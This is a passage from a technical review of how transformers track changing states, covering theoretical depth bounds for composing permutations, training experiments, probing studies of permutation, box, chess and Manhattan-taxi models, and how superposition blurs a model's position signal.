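The four merges in round 1 don't depend on each other, so the same layers can do them all at once. The same is true of the two merges in round 2. After round 3, the model can read off that a ball that started on the left ends up on the right. Eight swaps take three rounds, sixteen take four, and n take log2(n), rounded up. The swaps have to stay in order, but the model can merge any neighbours first.

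Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can carry this out for any machine with a finite number of states, including S5 and A5. At the start, each token holds its own rearrangement. In each round, every remaining token uses attention to fetch the combined rearrangement from the nearest earlier remaining token. A feedforward network then looks up the product of the two in a table, which for A5 has 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries. Half of the remaining tokens drop out before the next round. If the length isn't a power of two, a token at the end collects the leftover blocks. Each round takes several layers, partly because a transformer can only add to a token's numbers, so it has to subtract the old value to replace it.

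In total, a sequence of length n requires

4⌈log2(n)⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next table applies the formula to the depths of some real models.

| Layers | A model with this depth | Length the formula guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | OLMo 7B | 64 |
| 61 | DeepSeek V3 and V4-Pro | 16,384 |
| 80 | Llama 3.1 70B | 262,144 |
| 93 | Kimi K3 | 4,194,304 |
| 126 | Llama 3.1 405B | 1,073,741,824 |

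In their introduction, Merrill and Sabharwal give somewhat longer sequences, 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, but they don't round up the number of rounds. A sequence of length 107 needs seven rounds and therefore 33 layers.

The lengths in the table apply to a plain transformer with parameters chosen for this one task and one token per event. A language model also uses its layers to work out what the text means, and it may need several just to recognise that "she handed him the keys" is an update. Even so, the formula shows that a transformer can in principle do better than the one event per layer that Mozer and colleagues describe, because four more layers double the number of events it can track instead of adding four.

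The proof assumes idealized attention and log precision, whereas real models use ordinary attention and often store numbers in 16 bits. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) close most of this gap in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. Their construction also needs a depth proportional to log n, but it works with ordinary attention and rounded numbers. All the values it stores are −1, 0 or 1, and it writes each position in binary across several of them. Width therefore has to grow with log n too, but a modest width is enough to hold the state and the positions exactly. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens. They also find that rounding can break older constructions at short lengths, even with 32 bits.

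### When merging doesn't work

Merging works only if the combined effect of two events is about as simple as the effect of one. For example, any series of rearrangements of five objects has the same effect as one of the 120 possible rearrangements, so the table never has to grow.

Chess moves can have this property too. A move written as a start square and an end square copies the contents of the first square to the second and empties the first. A hundred such moves still reduce to a list of 64 entries, one for each square, showing which original square its contents came from, or "empty". Except for special moves such as castling, a model could merge the two halves of a game the same way it merges two swaps.

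Conditional updates are harder to merge. Under the rule "if the balance is below the price, refuse the order; otherwise subtract the price", the combined effect of two orders depends on the starting balance, so a merged update may have to give a separate result for every possible balance. Ten interacting accounts with a thousand possible balances each could require 10^30 results. A model that knows the starting balance doesn't need the merged update, but it must then apply the orders one at a time.

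For some problems, there is probably no good way to merge steps. One is circuit evaluation, which is like running a program of lines such as "x9 is true if x3 and x7 are both true", where each line uses the results of earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a depth proportional to log n, or to any fixed power of log n, can't be enough for this unless two other complexity classes, NC and P, are equal. Most researchers believe they are different, but this is also unproved. Mozer and colleagues' argument is strongest for tasks like this, in which every inference needs the result of the one before and nothing compact summarises the steps in between.

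A transformer can also have enough layers for a task in theory but need too many tokens to do it in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with 2⌈log2(n)⌉ + 18 layers can determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of n points. It first finds all routes of one step, then of up to two steps, four, eight and so on. By the formula, 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion points. But the method also needs n³ filler tokens, or about 10^28 for a network of that size. With 32 layers it can handle 128 points, which would need about two million filler tokens.

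### Depth and width in training runs

To test whether transformers can learn to use extra depth, Merrill and Sabharwal trained them on A5. Each input token was one of the 60 rearrangements, and at each token the model had to give the combined result of all the rearrangements so far. In one series of runs, they fixed the width at 512 and varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers. In the other, they fixed the depth at 6 layers and set the width to 128, 256, 512 or 1,024. For each model, they recorded the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate. They repeated each setting several times and kept the best result.

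They then fitted a line to each series. With d for depth, w for width and n for the length a model could handle, the fits are

d = 4.8 log2(n) − 15.8

n = 7.2 log2(w) − 41.7

In the depth fit, every 4.8 extra layers double the length, while doubling the width adds about seven rearrangements in the width fit. The depth fit explains 93% of the variation and the width fit 98%, although the width fit uses data from only four widths.

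| Layers | Width | Approximate parameters | Length according to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 19 million | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 75 million | 30 |
| 24 | 512 | 75 million | 313 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both models have the same number of parameters by the simple formula 12Ld², and both are within the range that Merrill and Sabharwal tested. Quadrupling the parameters by adding depth raises the length from about 23 to about 313, while quadrupling them by adding width raises it only to about 30.

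According to the fit, a six-layer model would need a width of about 2^49, or more than 500 trillion, to reach a length of 313 through width alone. That figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated from widths of at most 1,024. The theory requires only that width grow faster than any power of the length, which is a weaker condition than the exponential growth in the fit. All the width runs used six layers, so they don't show how much a deeper model would gain from being wider.

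The depth results have weaknesses too. Merrill and Sabharwal ran the 24-layer setting eight times and some others only three times, and keeping the best run favours the settings with more attempts. The main text describes sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, but according to the appendix, the training sequences went up to only 128 tokens in some runs and 512 in others. They also never tested the models on sequences longer than those used in training. So the experiment measures how long a sequence a model can learn to handle, not whether it has learned a rule that also works on longer ones.

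The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in the theoretical construction, and Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that the models learned something comparable but slightly less efficient. But at the lengths they tested, the trained models needed fewer layers than the construction does. For a length of 313, the construction requires 41 layers, while the fit gives 24. The two only match at a length of 67 million, where both give 109 layers. This may be partly because the trained models only had to be 95% accurate, whereas the construction is always right. The similar slope isn't proof that the models merge events in pairs, since other methods could also double the length they can handle every few layers.

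Teoh and colleagues provide a second comparison, on a task closer to ordinary prediction. They trained transformers on sequences of turns by taxis in Manhattan, which requires a model to track the taxi's location. An earlier study had used 12 layers with a width of 768. Teoh and colleagues used 48 layers with a width of 384, which by the plain formula gives exactly the same number of parameters, about 85 million. They report in an appendix that making the model deeper improved performance substantially, while making it wider had a negligible effect. They give no figures for this, and their scores can't be compared directly with the earlier study's because they also trained for six passes through the data instead of one. One of their measurements does support the claim about width. The final-layer values of their ordinary transformer varied along only about 160 effective dimensions, so a width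 of 384 already left plenty of room.

The same paper tests A5 with very shallow models. Two-layer transformers with a width of 512 failed on sequences of 36 rearrangements, even when trained on sequences that long. Teoh and colleagues attribute this to the circuit limit. But that limit concerns unbounded length, so it can't by itself show that two layers are too few for 36 rearrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal's fit is more useful here because it can be extended down to two layers, where it gives a length of about 13. Teoh and colleagues also trained a recurrent network alongside the transformer on sequences of 12. It had less than half as many parameters but was more than 95% accurate at 36, so total capacity doesn't seem to have been the problem.

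### What is computable and what training finds

These results make it unlikely that the depth limit alone explains why large language models lose track of short sequences. If 61 layers are enough in principle to track 16,384 rearrangements, a 61-layer model that fails after a dozen has not run out of layers, unless it applies the rearrangements one at a time or needs most of its layers for something else. The method a model uses depends on its training, which often fails to find methods that the layers could carry out.

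Even Merrill and Sabharwal's models needed help finding a good method, because training directly on long A5 sequences didn't work in early experiments. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that while a model still gets the early positions wrong, its errors at later positions are mostly noise and give it little to learn from. So they started with sequences of length 2 and kept doubling the length, whereas the text that language models learn from isn't ordered from short sequences to long ones.

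Other attempts have gone worse. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports that transformers with 275 million parameters never fully learned swap problems with 8 to 256 assignments, even at the lengths used in training. Presenting the less sensitive problems first helped only slightly, and with only one of the two kinds of transformer tested. Brösamle and Eckstein say their own construction "still overestimates learnability", since transformers are hard to train on tasks of this kind.

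Training can also fail on problems far easier than S5. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to tell whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even, which is the light-switch problem from the beginning and belongs to TC0. The models appeared unable to learn this from the string alone, but they did learn it when the input also contained filler tokens. The filler carries no information and adds no successive steps, so extra room to work in parallel can affect what a model learns even though it doesn't raise the limit that depth imposes.

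## Whether trained models learn the update rule or a shortcut

A model that has learned the update rule can give the same answers as one that has learned a shortcut on any sequence that resembles their training data. Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of accuracy. *Familiar accuracy* is the score on new sequences from the same source as the training data, such as more games between human chess players. *Out-of-distribution accuracy* is the score on sequences that obey the same rules but differ from the training data, such as by being longer or consisting of random legal moves.

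A model can score well on sequences like those in its training data whether it learned the update rule or a shortcut. Low accuracy on sequences unlike the training data suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove it. For example, a model that merges events in pairs over seven layers can cover only 128 events, so it will fail on longer sequences even though it combines every pair correctly.

The word "shortcut" is ambiguous. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), Liu and colleagues used it for methods that process a sequence in far fewer layers than there are events. Merging in pairs is a shortcut in that sense, and it is exact. Later authors often mean a worse kind of method, one that never applies the update rule. Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in what transformers can compute, but their experiments also confirmed that a transformer can learn a task up to a fixed length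 and still fail on longer sequences, as Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. Researchers have to look inside such a model or change its inputs to find out what it has learned.

### Two methods for the permutation task

Li and colleagues examined the internal computations of trained language models. In most experiments they used Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers. They trained it further to report the order of either three or five objects after every rearrangement, using about 900,000 sequences of 100 rearrangements each.

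They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to read the current order from the model's internal values. They also used *patching*, for which they took two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. While the model processed the second sequence, they replaced its internal values at one layer, for all tokens up to a certain position, with the values from the first. If the answer changed to that of the first sequence, those tokens still held information that the model went on to use. Repeating this at every layer and position shows how far along the text the effect of the first rearrangement has travelled by each layer.

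The distance the effect moved grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as it should if the model does one round of merging in each layer. If the model applied rearrangements one at a time, the effect would move only one token further with each layer. Li and colleagues found no sign of one-at-a-time updating in any of their models, and a 12-layer model that gets 100 rearrangements right can't be using a separate layer for each one.

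Some of the models first narrowed down the answer by using whether each rearrangement was even or odd, which depends on the number of swaps needed to produce it. In the earlier example, 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects, so it is odd. The rearrangement 12534 moves three objects in a circle, which takes two swaps, so it is even. Combining an odd and an even rearrangement gives an odd one, so the final order, D B A E C, must be one of the 60 odd orders. A model can work this out by counting the odd rearrangements and ignoring their sequence, which leaves 60 possible answers instead of 120.

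Models of this second kind computed whether the result was even or odd in their early layers, then found the correct order among those remaining by merging. In the runs with three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third, as expected if the model had narrowed the six orders to three but no further. Li and colleagues also found that some attention components in these models gave nearly all their weight to odd rearrangements. They found no such components in the models that only merged.

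Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, and beyond that accuracy fell steeply. The models that only merged tended to stay accurate on longer sequences. In a side experiment, five models were trained on short sequences first and then on longer ones. After training on sequences of 25 rearrangements, the two that only merged could handle 50, but the three that began with the even-or-odd count could not. Models that used the count still got even or odd right at lengths where they got the order wrong.

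With ideal merging, 12 layers could combine 4,096 rearrangements. A model that merges but fails soon after 100 therefore has enough layers to handle more, and has probably learned to merge only over the distances its training required. This is better than a bad shortcut, since the model does combine rearrangements correctly, but it is not a rule that works at any length.

Size had little effect on which method a model learned, and the largest models had more than 700 million parameters. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models usually learned pure merging if they had first trained on ordinary text, and the even-or-odd method if they had not. Changing only the order of the training examples sometimes changed the method. Models that first learned to report only whether the result was even or odd kept the even-or-odd method afterwards.

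### Collecting the facts when the question comes

Ordinary text doesn't give the state after every event, so training on it may not teach a language model to keep such a complete record. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied existing models without training them further. The test text lists the contents of seven boxes and then gives instructions to put an object in a box, take one out, or move one to another box. The model then has to complete a sentence about one of the boxes.

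Researchers trained a probe for each of 100 objects to predict which box the object was in from the model's internal values at the last word. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were right less than 30% of the time about objects that the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model's values at the last word encoded the contents of the box in question, but not of all seven boxes.

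The model didn't seem to work through the instructions for that box in order, either. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, and they weren't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant facts all at once, when the question shows which box matters. A simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a complicated form, so the result is good evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't keep a running record.

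The models used a shortcut to handle removals. When the text says to remove the jar from box 2, the model attaches a kind of "removed" mark to the word "jar", which makes "jar" a less likely answer for every box. Tang and colleagues showed this by erasing the mark, after which the model listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no effect. In the original test each object existed only once, so a model that ignored the box number was never wrong.

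They then wrote three kinds of text in which this method should fail. The table gives the share of cases in which the model wrongly left out the object.

| What happens in the text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| An object is "removed" from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 27% |
| An object leaves one box and later goes into another | 62% | 1% |

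Erasing the mark corrected 66% and 73% of the smaller model's errors in the first two cases, but only 24% in the third, where the model also has to get the order of the instructions right. The larger model did much better, and made very few errors on objects that came back. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that size caused the improvement. Even the larger model ignored the box number about half the time when the removal should have changed nothing.

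If a model uses this method, its errors on long sequences should depend less on the total number of events than on how many involve the same object. The model only has to find a few sentences when each object is involved in one or two events, however many other sentences there are, but if the same object moves twenty times, it has twenty conflicting sentences and no reliable way to put them in order. Length alone may be less of a problem, since Tang and colleagues found that the mark on the object, which the model actually used, stayed fairly stable as instructions accumulated, although the information about removals at the box number faded.

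These results look quite different from the orderly merging that Li and colleagues found. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because their instructions name the objects, which makes it less useful to represent each change of state. Another difference is that Li and colleagues trained their models on the task itself, with the correct state after every event.

### How much practice the rule takes

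Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how many training sequences a model needs to learn a tracking task when it only has to handle sequence lengths it saw in training. The main task was addition on a clock face, which is the same as the light-switch problem when the clock has two hours. They trained six-layer transformers and small recurrent networks from scratch and searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The next table gives the light-switch results. The LSTM is a common type of recurrent network.

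| Model | What training shows | Up to 5 events | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Final state only | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| Transformer | State after every event | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM | Final state only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| LSTM | State after every event | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Longer sequences make the task harder for the transformer. They make it slightly easier for the LSTM that is shown the state after every event, because each sequence contains more examples of the same update. More states make the task harder for both. For sequences of up to five events, going from 10 states to 100 raised the number of sequences the transformer needed from 1,700 to 8 million, and the number the LSTM needed from 447 to 13,300.

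To see whether a model reuses what it has learned at one length for the others, Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated a *sharing factor*:

κ = (N_2 + N_3 + ... + N_L) / N_joint

Here N_n is the number of sequences a separate model needs to learn length n alone, and N_joint is the number one model needs to learn all the lengths from 2 to L. The update rule is the same at every length, so a model that learns it from sequences of five events should need few additional sequences to learn length six, and its κ would be well above 1. If κ is about 1, the model learns each length as if it were a separate task.

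On a clock with five hours and sequences of up to ten events, κ was well above 1 for the recurrent networks, except when they had to write out all the intermediate results after reading the whole sequence. For transformers it was about 1 or lower in every setting. It was lowest, at 0.28, for transformers trained to write out their steps, which means that one such model needed more than three times as much data to learn all the lengths as the separate models needed in total. The pattern was the same on the permutation task with five objects.

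The transformers also failed when Ebrahimi and colleagues doubled the length. Even with the largest training sets, they scored at most a few points above chance, including on the light switch. Li and colleagues observed a less complete failure, since two of their models could go from 25 rearrangements to 50. The tasks and training differ in too many ways to say why.

These experiments used only small models. Transformers with two layers followed the same trends as those with six, but that is weak evidence about models with a hundred. The experiments do show that the result depends strongly on what information the training data contain. For the five-hour clock and up to 20 events, transformers needed 2 million sequences when the training data gave the state alongside each event, but only 1,700 when they wrote out the intermediate results afterwards and could read them back.

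*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the permutation task into Python sessions, which are more like text a language model might really read. Commands shuffle the values of five variables, and an occasional print command reveals part of the current state. The model is trained to predict the next token. If the whole state appeared after every command, the model could ignore everything before the last print. The further apart the prints are, the more updates it has to combine before its prediction can be checked.

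They first trained Qwen3-0.6B, an existing transformer with 600 million parameters, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell quickly as they increased the gap between reveals from one command to four. When a command could rearrange all five variables at once, the model didn't learn the task. They also trained three models of 280 million parameters from scratch on 15,000 sessions, with up to 64 commands and gaps of up to eight. The transformer among these also failed, but a recurrent network designed for state tracking learned the task and stayed accurate in longer sessions with wider gaps.

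The transformer may have been trained on too few examples. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers needed 2 million sequences to learn a task with five states, whereas five variables can be arranged in 120 orders. But the result still casts doubt on the idea that predicting text will eventually teach a model the rule. Stories, emails and program logs seldom state the whole situation after every change. If transformers need either frequent reports of the state or vast numbers of examples, a larger model trained on the same text might not get enough of either.

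### What human chess games hide

The clearest evidence that size helps comes from chess. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained models on 10 million human games from the website Lichess. After each move, the model had to give the complete position: the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it was, the remaining castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. An answer counted as correct only if all 75 parts were right.

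They tested the models on human games, on random legal games cut to the same lengths, and on random games at full length. Full-length random games averaged 328 moves, counting each player's moves separately, while human games averaged 69. The table shows the results for the four transformers. The recurrent networks they tested were of similar size, up to 43 million parameters.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Human games | Random games, same lengths | Random games, original lengths |
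|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 3 million | 26.7% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 256 | 8 million | 74.4% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 384 | 18 million | 99.86% | 92.5% | 59.5% |
| 6 | 512 | 37 million | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |

The largest transformer made more than 60 times as many errors on random games as on human games of the same length. It followed 99.6% of the human games without a mistake, but only 76.6% of the random ones. Judged on human games alone, the problem looks solved at 18 million parameters.

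Every move in the random games also occurred somewhere in the training data, so unfamiliar moves can't explain the gap. When Walker and Lyons left out all the positions that had occurred in training, the largest transformer still got 99.95% right, so it hadn't just memorized positions from human games. It had learned something that also works in new positions, as long as they come from games played by people.

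Human habits make a shortcut possible. Suppose a move is written as e1 to g1. Early in a human game, this is usually White castling, so the rook moves too. In a random game, it could easily be a queen or rook moving along the back row. A model that assumes castling will seldom be wrong about human games. Larger models can store more of these patterns and their exceptions, so their accuracy on human games can approach 100% even if they haven't fully learned the rules. At that point, testing on human games can no longer show whether a model has learned the update rule or a shortcut.

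The larger transformers must also have learned more of the actual rule, because accuracy on random games of normal length rose from 12% to 97%, and knowing how people play helps very little with random moves. From 18 to 37 million parameters, errors fell by a factor of about three on both kinds of game, so the relative gap between the two error rates remained large.

Long random games were much harder. The largest transformer got 99.99% of positions right in the first 20 moves, 80% after about 170 moves, and almost none after 400. Part of this decline is probably a failure to count, because the correct answer includes a move number and human games rarely last that long. Across the long games, it got the board right in 81% of positions and the counters right in 85%. Even after 400 moves, about 96% of the individual parts of its answers were correct.

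The largest recurrent networks scored between 96.6% and 99.0% on random games of normal length, so at that size the transformer was no worse than the weakest of them. At 8 million parameters, the recurrent networks were far ahead, scoring 75% to 88% against the transformer's 39%. Increasing size made up for much of the transformer's design disadvantage, but depth and width grew together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Training also provided a full description of the board after each move, which a language model hardly ever sees when it reads chess games.

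### Why two nearly identical tasks come apart

What a model learns can carry over to longer sequences on one task but not on another that looks almost the same. Yang and colleagues tested two tasks that use strings of the letters a and b. In the first, every string consists of the blocks ab and bbaa, in any order. In the second, the blocks are ab and aabb. The model reads a string letter by letter and has to report how far it has got in the current block. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, transformers could handle much longer strings in the first task, but not in the second.

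A running score that goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b shows why. In the first task, the score is −1 both after the first b of a bbaa block, when another b must follow, and after bba, when an a must follow. A model can tell these positions apart by counting how often the score has reached −1 and −2. Each complete bbaa block reaches −1 twice and −2 once, and ab blocks never go below zero. So when the score is −1, the string is at bba if the count of −1s is exactly twice the count of −2s, and at the first b if it is one more than twice.

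In the second task the ambiguous score is 1, which occurs after a and after aab. Compare these two strings:

| String so far | Score after each letter | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| abaab | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 | only b |
| aabba | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 | a or b |

Both have reached 1 three times, 0 once and 2 once, with the same letters each time, so these counts can't distinguish them. The model has to track whether the score was most recently at 0 or at 2, which requires a memory that each new event overwrites. Yang and colleagues prove that even counts built on other counts can't determine which came last for strings of every length.

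Attention can easily count at any length, but to pick out the latest event, the model has to give one token much more weight than all the others. A weighting that is strong enough among 50 tokens may be too weak among 500. This may explain why counting carries over to longer inputs and picking out the latest event doesn't.

Yang and colleagues worked out exactly which tasks with a finite number of states this kind of counting can solve, and tested the prediction on 125 of them. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 letters, chose the settings that did best on long strings, and tested them on up to 500 letters. The models remained nearly perfect on the tasks that counting can solve and soon failed on the others. The pattern was the same on the 100 tasks they repeated with ten times as much data, so more examples of the same length don't seem to be enough.

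Across the four levels of difficulty described earlier, the successes include every write-once problem, only some overwrite problems, and no problem that needs a wrap-around counter or swaps of five objects. The light switch is therefore among the failures, although a transformer with a fixed number of layers can in principle solve it at every length. This agrees with what Ebrahimi and colleagues found when they doubled the length.

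Yang and colleagues made the test stricter than ordinary reading. They gave the models no information about each letter's position, and they put a separator after every letter so that the latest one wasn't directly available when the model had to answer. Real language models usually have information about positions, and Yang and colleagues expect the boundary to be different for them. A chatbot may therefore be able to find the latest value of a variable in a long program, even though models with the same kind of memory failed this test.

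## Whether wrong turns show a missing map: the Manhattan taxi model

When a model fails on unfamiliar sequences, it may have learned the wrong rule, or learned the right rule and lost track of the state. Two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan.

### Learning a city from lists of turns

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a transformer could learn a street map from directions alone. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training route listed a starting point and a destination, then compass directions such as "N" or "SE", and finally an end marker. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The update rule is the street map, which determines where each turn leads.

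Each of the three models learned from a different kind of route. The first learned only from the shortest routes between places where real taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. The second learned from "noisy" shortest routes, which avoid streets slowed by imaginary traffic. The third learned from random walks, in which the taxi turned at random and the destination was wherever it stopped. The first model had 12 layers and a width of 768. The other two each had 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and 1.5 billion parameters.

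By the usual measures, all three models did very well. On new routes, the turn they ranked highest was legal almost 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of the complete routes they generated were legal. A probe of the last layer correctly identified the taxi's current intersection 91% to 99% of the time.

### Why legal turns are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions, so it would pass a test of single moves without tracking the discs.

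Longer sequences can reveal differences between states that a single move misses. Suppose the board has six rows, and the first column holds three discs on one board and five on another. One more disc in that column is legal on both boards, but two more are legal only on the first. The *distinction* metrics apply this idea to two histories that lead to different states, using the continuations that the model allows after one but not the other. Recall is the share of the real differences that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

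The *compression* metric checks for the opposite mistake. A taxi that goes north and then east around a block reaches the same corner as one that goes east and then north, so both can take the same routes from there. Vafa and colleagues took two histories of equal length that ended at the same intersection with the same destination. They generated 30 continuations of the first history. The pair passed only if the model gave every move in those continuations a probability above 1% when they followed the second history.

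The researchers also tested detours by replacing the model's choice at some turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal routes, 10% of turns replaced | Legal routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 35% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 5% | 37% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
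| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The compression score depends heavily on the 1% threshold. At a threshold of 0.01%, the random-walk model passed 79% of compression tests, and its distinction recall was still 97%. At 0.0001%, it passed 99%, but its recall fell to 11%. No threshold gave a perfect result, but the model looks much closer to perfect at 0.01% than at 1%.

### The map with impossible streets

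Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that the models' routes implied. For the random-walk model, they generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and had an algorithm build a map from them, using real streets wherever it could. When a route contained an illegal turn, the algorithm added an imaginary street, choosing the one that let the route continue legally for longest. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers.

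As a control, "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" also drew a map from correct routes with turns changed at random, at the same error rate as the model. This map was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the model's routes, so the model's errors were not random slips. But the control doesn't rule out a model that has the right map and is sometimes wrong about where the taxi is. Such a model would choose turns that are legal at some other intersection, and the algorithm would draw them as streets that don't exist.

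Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". They found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games passed none of the compression tests, while one trained on random legal games passed 98%. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's choices, the championship model finished 5% of its games legally and the random-game model finished 97%. Vafa explains in an MIT article, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, that random play includes bad moves champions would never make, so training on it in theory exposes a model to the full range of possible moves.

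### What a model reuses on a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues looked at what models carry over to a new task. They randomly labelled each Othello board 0 or 1, trained a model further on 100 labelled examples, and recorded how it labelled other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that organizes what it knows around the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to games that lead to different boards.

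The transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, where 1 is perfect, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had never seen Othello before the labelled examples scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not made the transformer use the board as its starting point for a new task. When models confused two boards, the boards were especially likely to have the same legal next moves. A model that only has to predict the next move can treat such boards as the same, at least for that move.

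In the paper's best-known experiment, a transformer learned to predict simulated planetary orbits almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different, meaningless law for each sample of solar systems.

These results show that a model can predict well without knowledge it readily reuses on new tasks. They don't show what knowledge it uses for its original task, because further training on a new task may not draw on everything the model has learned. Vafa and colleagues preferred this method to internal probes partly because a probe can find information the model never uses.

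### Finding the map inside

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model that Vafa and colleagues released. For each intersection, they averaged the model's internal values over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections, which gave a pattern of numbers characteristic of that intersection. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average was closest to the model's current values. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

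To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited it to put the taxi at a different intersection. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one turn east of its destination, so the right move is west. Intersection T is one turn south of the same destination, so the right move from there is north. At layer 11, the researchers subtracted the pattern for X and added the pattern for T. If the model uses the pattern to locate the taxi, it should now choose north. In 200 such cases, the model chose the right move for T 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections and 0% without an edit.

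The evidence about streets is good but less complete. In 99.4% of cases, the pattern for an intersection revealed exactly which turns were legal there. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's pattern and gave the model a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most in 77% of cases. Probes trained to predict the next intersection were right 89% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

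The model also kept a running record of its position. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the position information attached to earlier moves cut the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping it for only the last six moves gave 91.7% accuracy. Rides last up to 99 moves, yet the position is readable at layer 18, so the model must process many moves at once, as the permutation models do.

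To choose which way to go, the model uses the map, its current position and a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this signal, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of distant destinations that the taxi reached fell from 94% to 23%. Someone who saw only these failed rides might conclude that the map was missing.

### How the model loses its place

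A space with 1,600 dimensions can hold at most 1,600 patterns that are completely separate from one another. The model stores patterns for about 4,500 intersections, so some must overlap, which is known as *superposition*. The model packs them much more tightly than necessary, with 90% of the variation between patterns in only 244 dimensions.

Because of the overlap, a signal for one intersection also registers more weakly at others. On average, the closest neighbour in this space registers about 67% of the signal. If the true intersection has a signal of 100, the neighbour has 67, a margin of 33. If the true signal drops to 50, the margin is only about 17, and the same amount of noise can now make the wrong intersection's signal stronger.

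Most such mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. If the model briefly mistakes one for another, its next turn is probably still legal, and the positions recorded for earlier moves help it recover. Vafa and colleagues found the same grouping by legal moves in Othello and regarded it as a sign of a missing world model, but in the taxi model it exists alongside patterns that identify individual intersections.

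The position signal becomes weak on rides that are unlike the training data. In the map-drawing test, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The taxi therefore more often reached positions that are very rare in training, with at least 60 moves behind it and at least 20 still to go. These made up 5.4% of positions in the test, compared with 0.1% on ordinary rides, but 57% of the rides that went wrong with an illegal turn did so there.

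Overlap accounts most directly for only about half of the illegal turns in this test, in which similar patterns either outweighed the true one or added their own turns to the model's options. In another 29%, the true signal was so weak that the model picked up an intersection whose pattern hardly overlapped with the true one. This kind of failure made up 49% of the illegal turns on the detour test.

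Beckmann and colleagues also dispute what a failed compression test means. They inspected 94 failing pairs, and in every one the model had correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes. They then kept pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. 98% of pairs passed when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away, but only 17% passed when it was more than 60 moves away. The starting position was equally clear in both cases, but the longer continuations gave the model more chances to lose track of its position.

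### What a stronger position signal restored

If the map is sound and the position is blurred, supplying a clear position should fix the behaviour. Beckmann and colleagues added the pattern for the correct intersection after every move and reran the three tests.

| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
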